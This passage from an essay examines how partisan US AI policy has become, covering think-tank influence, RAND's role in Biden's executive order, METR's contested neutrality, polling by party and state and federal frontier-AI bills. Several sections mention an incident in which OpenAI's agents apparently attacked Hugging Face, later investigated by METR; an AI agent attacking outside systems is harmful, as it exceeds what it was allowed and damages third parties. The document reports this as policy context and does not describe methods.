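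He argues that party-aligned think tanks help cause such shifts by redefining issues, persuading party leaders and publishing analysis that contradicts nonpartisan estimates. Some of his evidence comes from congressional testimony. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* presents his counts of witnesses from the six largest party-aligned think tanks, three on the right (Heritage, AEI and Cato) and three on the left (the Center for American Progress, New America and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities). Their share of witnesses jumped when Congress cut its own analytical agencies in the mid-1990s, fell back somewhat, and rose again from the mid-2000s. Over the same period, witnesses from CBO, OTA and the Congressional Research Service became less common. Committees also called more experts from these think tanks on subjects that divided the parties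 more.

Fagan thinks the cuts pushed Congress towards partisan sources. That is plausible, but the Republicans who made the cuts in 1995 would probably have invited more conservative witnesses anyway. Partisan experts could create disagreement between the parties, but that disagreement could also create demand for partisan experts. In either case, neutral advisers would face more competition just as an issue became partisan.

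### What committees cite

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) tested these ideas on a much larger scale in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*. They traced citations among roughly 2 million American policy documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies produced between 1998 and 2021. The work that government documents cited came most often from think tanks if it drew on scientific publications, and mostly from other parts of the government if it had no scientific references. Congress and the agencies apparently look outside the government for the kind of expertise that an AI group would offer.

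Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, especially in the House. This agrees with the survey in which congressional staffers preferred information from think tanks that shared their ideology. The citations are stronger evidence in one respect, because they show what committees did rather than what staffers said they would do.

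Think tanks also mostly cited their own side. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. There were more left-leaning think tanks (72, against 49 on the right), which may explain part of the difference. But the left had also become more insular over time, while the right showed no clear trend. Mann and Ornstein had described Republican politicians as ignoring outside evidence, so the more polarized side can differ between politicians and the groups that advise them.

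The results are more encouraging for neutral groups when documents use science. Where both the citing and the cited document referred to scientific publications, think tanks were less likely to cite their own side, and less likely still when the science was influential. The left and the right both cited non-ideological organisations more, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, but did not cite each other more. A neutral body can apparently supply evidence that both sides will use, even when they ignore each other.

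Kim and colleagues caution that they found an association, and that scientific evidence may not be the cause. Less divisive subjects might attract more science. A citation also doesn't show that the person citing a report agreed with it or described it accurately. The data end in 2021, before most of the political fight over AI.

Kim and colleagues classified many think tanks partly by the positions they had taken on bills in Congress, so a group that endorsed bills from both parties could still be labelled "non-ideological". The findings therefore favour groups without a clear political side, including some that advocate across party lines. They don't show whether endorsing nothing would help an AI group further.

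### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Politicians can quickly turn on one of those non-ideological bodies, as they later did on RAND. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the influence of Open Philanthropy. The grant-maker had given RAND $5.5 million that April to study the risks of advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He had also recently become a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given CSET, which Matheny had founded, $97 million in two grants.

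All the organisations defended their independence. RAND said it had strict rules to stop funders influencing its results, and CSET said it had complete control over its research. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that had also received Open Philanthropy money, said it took no institutional positions on policy.

A rule against institutional positions doesn't stop an organisation's experts from taking positions of their own. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He told recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't finished. Matheny also recommended licensing to a House committee and in The Washington Post. Experts can hold views without binding their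 employer, but a legislator who opposed licensing had little reason to care whether RAND had formally endorsed it.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for developers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Governments often ask research organisations for technical help, and RAND could have given the same help to a Republican president. But an AI researcher in the Politico report, quoted by Liberty Nation, thought RAND had gone further by being the "initial recommender" of key provisions, and had changed from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation".

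Technical advice and advocacy can be hard to tell apart. If the White House had already decided to require reports and asked RAND which models to cover, RAND was answering a technical question. If RAND proposed the reports and the White House agreed, RAND was doing something much closer to advocacy, but the public couldn't see it. A neutral adviser could reduce suspicion by publishing its advice and offering the same advice to the other party.

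Some of the scrutiny came from leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee, who wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the government's AI Safety Institute. They were worried about how the institute would choose and fund outside research groups. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* connects their letter to RAND's expected role.

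The harshest criticism came from Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to Matheny less than two months before the presidential election, Cruz demanded a detailed account of RAND's work on the order and the names of everyone involved. He noted that the order included all six recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony. He listed RAND's links to Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and accused RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor social media.

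Parts of the letter are weak. For example, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But RAND's role in the order and its funding were real, and its policy of not advocating didn't address either.

### Whether avoiding advocacy protected RAND

RAND seems to have survived as an institution. RAND's *How We're Funded* attributes about $334 million of its fiscal 2025 revenue, or around 70% of the listed total, to federal agencies. Open Philanthropy also kept supporting it, with a further $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to allocate, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025).

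These figures can't show that neutrality protected RAND. Some of the money probably came from contracts agencies signed before Trump returned to office. RAND's clients also range from the Air Force to the health department, and most have no reason to care about its AI work. RAND, like CBO, would be inconvenient to replace. CSET depended almost entirely on one donor in 2023, so it would have been in much more danger if officials had decided to avoid anyone that donor funded.

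RAND's reputation did not protect the executive order either. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. An organisation can keep its clients even if its ideas become associated with one party.

### Leicht's claim that neutral experts are finished

Leicht made part of this argument in his 2025 essay, under the heading "No More Neutral Experts". He wrote that in 2023 advocates could present AI safety to conservatives as national security and to liberals as a way to restrain big technology companies, because neither group had heard much about it. Two years later, he argued, this no longer worked. He thought that renaming AI safety "AI security" would achieve little unless advocates also changed some of their policies, because politicians would recognise the same people asking for the same things.

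A reader of the essay compared this to the debate in the 1950s and early 1960s about banning nuclear tests. Scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists, notably the physicist Edward Teller, disputed their claims. According to research the reader cited, the dispute weakened the public image of scientists as objective experts. An AI group could lose its authority in the same way once each party has experts who contradict the other's, even without a scandal over the group's funding.

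Leicht was probably right about experts who want to give politicians a general introduction to AI. He was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody would want neutral experts at all. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, to become one of the outside evaluators that companies and the White House would trust.

METR had an obvious claim to that role, but its neutrality was in dispute. Curi reports that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism and AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and it tells donors that it doesn't accept gifts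 from employees of frontier developers either.

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism made links to the movement more damaging, and Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of its members leaned left. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, treats research organisations, advocacy groups and political committees as parts of one network. A research group that had never endorsed a bill could therefore be grouped with a super PAC.

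Other critics worry that evaluators are too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a forum of 12 evaluation organisations and finds that many share funders, board members and former employees with each other, with effective altruist charities or with AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar links to the groups that inspected them. He thinks that having a charity between the industry and its evaluators doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

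METR will probably displease both kinds of critic, much as television news displeased both groups of students in Vallone and colleagues' study. But the hostile media effect doesn't invalidate their complaints, because the personal and financial links are real. Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Someone could accept every fact in METR's report on Hugging Face and still answer yes. Declining to endorse bills wouldn't change that person's mind, though a second investigator with different funders and no ties to OpenAI might.

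METR still has an audience for now. On September 30, twelve days after Curi's article, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the Senate, according to METR. Some senators may have trusted METR, and others may have had few alternatives, since OpenAI had let hardly anyone else see its agents' unedited reasoning. Such dependence helped CBO survive, but METR can't count on it, because no law requires companies to give it access, and they or the White House could choose another evaluator next time.

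## How partisan AI policy has become

METR can serve senators of both parties only while both want to hear its findings. That depends on how partisan AI policy has become, which differs among voters, politicians and the White House. Most voters in both parties want more regulation, though Democrats want it more. Republican politicians are divided, and President Trump opposes strong rules.

### What voters want

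Small differences in wording can change AI poll results. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and noticed that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in one survey. It therefore makes little sense to subtract one pollster's party gap from another's. Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change.

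The most direct question comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each. In June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little", while only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans answered "too much". Most of the gap between the parties comes from the "about right" answer, which 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of Trump's government rather than a view about AI.

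The table compares this question with four others that pollsters have asked more than once. The Annenberg Center also asked the one about data centres. The other three come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports its figures on concern, and Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports those on confidence.

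| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | −13, then +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | February 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% | −16, then +13 |
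| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | February 2026: Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% | −1, then +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Spring 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | Summer 2026: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | +24, then +22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Spring 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | Summer 2026: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | +18, then +15 |

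A few years ago, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. In 2021, only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. By 2025, that share had risen by 20 points, while Republican concern had fallen from its 2023 level.

The reversal on government regulation probably has little to do with AI. Members of each party doubted the government when the other party's president ran it, Republicans under Biden and Democrats under Trump. Control of the presidency is a weaker explanation for the change in views of AI companies. The parties' voters were equally doubtful about the companies in 2024 but 12 points apart by early 2026, perhaps because Democrats had started to associate the companies with Trump.

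The partisan gap on regulation didn't measurably grow during 2026. It shrank by two points between the Annenberg surveys, but each survey included only about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so a change that small could easily be due to chance. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in both parties.

Polls from that autumn used other questions and found gaps of a similar size. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in a late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious that month.

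Democratic and Republican voters are closer together on particular safeguards. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Star-Telegram reported a June 2026 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for AI. The Institute is trying to influence AI policy, so its question wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

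Democrats and Republicans are much further apart when a question involves other countries. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* describes a May 2026 poll in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead the world in AI. This division makes bipartisan support harder to win for a group like PauseAI US, whose main demand is a global treaty, than for a group that asks for domestic AI testing, which majorities in both parties already support.

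### When the question names a politician

Voters haven't decided which party to trust with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% thought Democrats would handle it better, 21% chose Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even among people who identify with a party, only about half preferred their own side on AI. In an April Fox News poll, nearly all respondents picked a party and split almost evenly, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans. About one in eight Republicans chose the Democrats.

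Opinions on AI regulation split sharply by party when the question names politicians. In the spring, the Annenberg Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that this was the smallest gap of the eight, and that about a fifth of each party thought the two would have done about the same.

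The Center rightly presents this as a sign that AI is less polarised than other issues, but the gap on immigration, inflation and the economy was only about ten points larger, and voters have had decades to take sides on those. People who broadly agree about AI rules will still divide if they think they are choosing between Trump and a Democrat. A group that wants Republican support therefore has good reason to keep its bill from being seen as a rebuke to the president, and its opponents would benefit from describing it that way.

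### Doug Fiefia and the White House

Among Republican politicians, the clearest disagreement is between the White House and state legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who used to work at Google, introduced an AI Transparency Act, HB 286, in the 2026 session. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill gave companies 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office and gave whistleblowers a right to sue.

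On February 12 the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a memo opposing HB 286. The full text of *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence, which says the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" and gives no legal argument. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without offering any changes that would make it acceptable. This was surprising because Trump's December order on state AI laws had hinted that it would spare child-safety measures, as Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) notes. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

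Fiefia was running for that Senate at the time. *Election 2026 Artificial Intelligence* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that he made AI regulation a centrepiece of his campaign. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* describes him attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money". He beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the June Republican primary and won the seat in November.

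People in Utah had other explanations for the result. A political scientist interviewed in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) mentioned Fiefia's popularity with his constituents, a wish for change, and resentment of McCay's part in designing a new state flag. McCay blamed the national mood about petrol, food and housing costs, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Neither mentioned AI safety. The race is therefore weak evidence that Republican voters demand AI rules, but better evidence that a Republican can defy the White House on AI, talk about it constantly, and still win a primary easily.

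Other state lawmakers share Fiefia's view. Axios reported that several Republican-led states were pursuing transparency bills that many of their legislators saw as centrist. In June, Fiefia joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the draft Great American AI Act. He also leads a task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat.

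The bill that most threatens Fiefia's approach is also bipartisan. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. One section would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which were the core of HB 286. States could still keep rules that protect minors. The proposal Trahan summarized in November would let more protective state laws stand. On preemption, a politician's level of government can matter as much as their party, as the Senate vote on the moratorium had already suggested.

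State Republicans aren't fully independent of the White House, though. Utah's Republican-controlled Senate let the bill die after a one-sentence White House memo. A legislator who privately likes a transparency bill may still decide it isn't worth a fight with a president from the same party.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a review of security risks. But on September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Some leaders of AI companies were then calling for a slowdown so that regulators could catch up. Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would help China, as Ortutay and Sanders report.

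Three weeks later he created a task force on the subject. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. By early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

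In about two months, Trump had gone from dismissing the danger of AI to accepting that the government should manage some of it, but his position on strong regulation had hardly changed. An adviser who offers to help the government test models may find the White House more welcoming than it was in September, while a group that wants Congress to license frontier developers would probably still face a veto. Trump also made the friendlier remarks close to the midterm elections, so they may reflect what he thought voters wanted to hear more than what he would sign.

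In an AP-NORC poll conducted two weeks after the "hoax" remark, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly. Only 31% of all adults approved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Whether the parties treat experts differently

Mann and Ornstein thought Republicans had become less willing than Democrats to accept evidence and to compromise. If that holds for AI, the two parties will respond differently to the same report from an adviser.

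Trust in scientists has fallen further among Republicans than among Democrats. *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*, from The Journalist's Resource, cites a 2025 survey of 31,062 adults. The share of Republicans with high trust in scientists had dropped from 54% in 2020 to 26%, and the share of Democrats from 67% to 50%. The gap between the parties grew from 13 points to 24.

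People who work in politics are divided by party in their trust in scientists too. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, surveyed about 3,500 congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists, journalists and others in 2025 or shortly before. Among respondents, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely.

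The same paper traced scientific references in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from ideological think tanks, up to 2021. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. Furnas and colleagues also found that when a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, the change added an average of 196 scientific citations over the next two-year Congress.

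The parties differ in which science they cite as well as how much. Of the papers that committee documents cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with the roughly 59% expected if party made no difference. Choosing different subjects explains only part of this gap. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers between them, but had only one in common. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited research on how the effects are distributed, and the right-leaning one mostly cited research on employment.

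Furnas and colleagues caution that Republicans may use other kinds of evidence that the databases don't cover, and that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may study questions that interest Democrats more. They also fault both parties for the lack of overlap, since neither was drawing on the whole literature.

In *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argue that the Republican Party is the vehicle of an ideological movement that wants limited government, while the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups that each want particular policies. In *Polarized by Degrees* (2024), they add that Democrats have become the party of college graduates and defer more to credentialed experts, whom Republicans increasingly distrust. On this account, Republicans would judge an AI bill by whether it expands the government, and Democrats by which groups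 it helps.

### What carries over to AI

In AI policy too, a university's name or a long list of references probably helps a briefing more in a Democratic office than in a Republican one. The parties also want answers to different questions. AP-NORC found that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. A neutral group that wants both parties to use its work may have to study both sets of questions, even if it thinks only one is important.

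Grossmann and Hopkins's description of the Democrats fits the loose alliance of unions, parents and data centre opponents well, but their description of the Republicans fits less neatly. Fiefia's bill expanded regulation, yet it cleared a Republican-led committee without dissent. The administration opposed the bill as contrary to its agenda, but it was also overriding the states, which limited-government conservatives usually dislike.

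Republicans who distrust scientists may still support AI rules. Technology companies hold much of the expertise on frontier AI, and many Republicans distrust them too, so suspicion of elites can lead Republicans towards regulation, as it has with Steve Bannon. Until recently, Republicans were also more worried about AI than Democrats were, even though they already trusted scientists less. Changes in the two parties' confidence in government regulation of AI don't show the same asymmetry as their trust in scientists.

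The citation study's more basic limit is that its data end before AI safety became a major subject in Congress. Nobody has yet shown that Republican committees ignore research on AI more than Democratic ones do.

### The comparison with climate change

In Pew figures published in 2023, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. That 55-point gap is more than twice the 22- to 24-point gaps in 2026 polls on AI regulation, speed and risk. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but voters are much less polarised on AI than on climate change.

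The climate gap grew in a less reassuring way. A decade earlier, 58% of Democrats had called climate change a major threat, while the Republican share was about the same as in 2023. The gap then widened mostly because Democrats became more worried, as also happened with AI between 2021 and 2025.

Fagan's account of the Republican platforms of 2008 and 2012 shows how quickly party leaders can change position. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, compares how often politicians from each party appeared in American news coverage of climate change with Republican opinion over time. Democratic politicians were the more prominent advocates of action, and Republican scepticism tended to rise after their messages increased. Merkley and Stecula think many Republicans learned that climate action was a Democratic cause and reacted against it. Timing alone can't prove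 this, since Democrats may have spoken up just when a bill was also provoking industry campaigns and opposition from conservative broadcasters.

If they are right, neither usual explanation is quite adequate. Republican leaders didn't have to persuade their voters from scratch, because hearing Democrats was enough to move some of them. Advocates didn't have to say anything partisan either, but they did have some influence over who spoke for the cause. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president and presidential candidate, was an effective messenger to people who liked him but a poor one to Republicans.

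The timing suggests that party leaders did more than recent campaigns to make AI policy partisan. Republican concern about AI had already fallen by June 2025, before AI super PACs existed in their present form. Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about AI companies by February 2026, months before the Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together appeared. Trump had also repealed Biden's order and attacked state AI laws before those groups appeared. Advocates who helped with Biden's order, or praised it without seeking Republican support, may have made AI regulation look more Democratic, but the polls can't separate their influence from that of the two presidents.

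Merkley and Stecula's argument implies that Republican support for regulation could fall over the next two years if the new Democratic majority holds the hearings Casar promised, even if every hearing is fair. Neutral groups can't do much to prevent this, but cross-party advocates could at least make sure that Republican voters also hear from Republicans who want AI rules.

Whether such Republicans speak up will depend partly on what happens to those who already have. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and lost his primary runoff the next year by roughly 70% to 30%. He had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout, but other Republicans concluded that acting on climate was politically dangerous. Fiefia won by almost the same margin. He says he will keep working on AI in the Utah Senate, where his last bill failed.

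## What each approach has achieved in law and elections

Fiefia won an election and failed to pass a bill in the same year, so either result alone would misrepresent his approach. Judging an AI policy group is even harder because advisers, campaigners and super PACs often work on the same fight. By the end of 2026, California and New York had laws on frontier AI. Congress had refused to block such laws but hadn't passed one of its own.

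### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of its budget bill, and senators then weakened it. According to The Markup (2025), the revised moratorium would have lasted five years and covered only states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

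The moratorium's defeat was mostly a victory for open advocacy across party lines. Leicht calls the alliance against it "almost impossibly broad". It ranged from Democratic insiders to the populist right and included unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups. After the vote, Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!"

The win was harder than the margin makes it look. Once Blackburn abandoned her compromise, the moratorium's supporters couldn't win and had little to gain from voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on a few Republican votes, and conservative activists and governors were best placed to sway those votes. Many of these activists and governors cared more about children, musicians or the powers of the states than about AI catastrophes,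 so they might have defeated the moratorium without help from AI safety groups.

Neutral advisers may have helped too. A briefing on which state laws the moratorium would suspend could have worried a senator whose state had several such laws. But a senator who changed their mind after a briefing had no reason to say so publicly.

### California's second attempt

In California, neutral advice and open advocacy led to the same law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Encode had co-sponsored. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise him on frontier AI. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, without endorsing a particular bill.

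State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built his next bill, SB 53, around similar ideas. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The new law requires much less of companies. SB 1047 required a "kill switch" for shutting down unsafe models and had steeper penalties, according to a newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology policy organisation. SB 53 caps the fine for a violation at $1 million.

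Perhaps the advocates kept a bill before the legislature, while the experts' report gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the first version, a respectable reason to sign the second. But he might have signed a bill this mild without the report. The federal moratorium had also failed less than three months earlier, so he could expect the law to take effect. Nobody can tell which of these factors mattered most.

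Some of the tougher ideas came back within a year. Newsom has since signed SB 813, under which a state agency will choose independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Neither contains a kill switch. Supporters of SB 1047 would have got more, and sooner, if Newsom had signed it in 2024, but they did better by returning with smaller bills than they would have by giving up.

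### New York's RAISE Act

Experts and campaigners were less separate in New York. Bores, who has a computer science degree, wrote the RAISE Act with help from the Secure AI Project, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, including much smaller fines, that brought it closer to California's law.

Leading the Future had already announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, though she may have had the threat in mind when she asked for changes. In 2026 the network's co-founder, Josh Vlasto, cited its support for the act to show that it didn't oppose state laws, according to CNBC. By then the network was spending millions of dollars against Bores, who had written the law. Its change of position after negotiators softened the law suggests that the industry had got much of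 what it wanted.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

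In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

ARI had started running ads against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, earlier that week. Carson, ARI's president and a leader of Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a maximum, and that states had protected families from new technology while Congress did nothing. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption.

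The disagreement depends partly on what counts as regulating "development". If a state forbade chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, Trahan could say that the law regulates a product's use. A company could answer that it has to retrain its model to comply, so the state is regulating development. If courts agreed with the company, the draft would override much more than frontier safety laws, as its critics feared. Carson's objection would be much weaker if courts agreed with Trahan.

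By Leicht's account, the draft's opponents were also holding out for a better deal, and later proposals do seem better from their point of view. A September draft in the Senate would have let the government block unsafe models, and by November Trahan was describing a proposal that left more protective state laws in place. But in the meantime OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Democrats had won Congress, so the groups may have been right to wait because of events they didn't control. Waiting also had a drawback, because no federal safety rules applied during that time.

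The advertisements probably didn't kill the draft. House Democrats, unions and consumer advocates were objecting within hours of its release, and even Leicht thinks it was unlikely to pass. He worries more that other legislators will see what happened to Trahan and avoid offering compromises. Trahan herself wasn't deterred, and seven weeks later she was an original cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft.

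### Diverse coalitions and committee votes

*Prioritized Interests* (2020), by the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz, compared lobbying on several thousand bills in Congress with the bills that committees chose to consider. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters represented many different kinds of interests. The number of supporters and the size of their campaign contributions were not clearly related to a bill's progress.

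On this evidence, a frontier AI bill backed by a union, a church group, a software company and a children's charity has a better chance than one backed by ten AI safety groups. Lorenz thinks committee leaders treat varied support as a sign that a bill can pass, which helps them avoid working on bills that can't. The result favours cross-party advocates such as ARI over groups that work alone. A neutral adviser has no obvious role, since it can't join a bill's supporters without endorsing the bill.

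But some bills may both attract varied supporters and clear committee because they are popular or uncontroversial. Bills can also stall after committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer of 2026, and that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The unions and child-safety groups that opposed Trahan's draft made up a more varied coalition than most AI bills attract, but Lorenz studied only the coalitions supporting bills, so his results don't show how much harm such opposition does.

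### The Senate talks of September 2026

That September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, came close to introducing a stronger bill than the House draft. They were negotiating on September 10, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it within a week.

Cruz's part in this is surprising, given his attack on RAND and his fight for the moratorium. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were discussing a legal duty for companies to design safe AI products, with a role for federal courts. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

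Events seem to have done more than lobbying to start the talks. LaCasse attributes the talks largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed members of both parties. Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's part in it, and Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. The planned panel included both a campaigner and a member of a supposedly neutral investigation.

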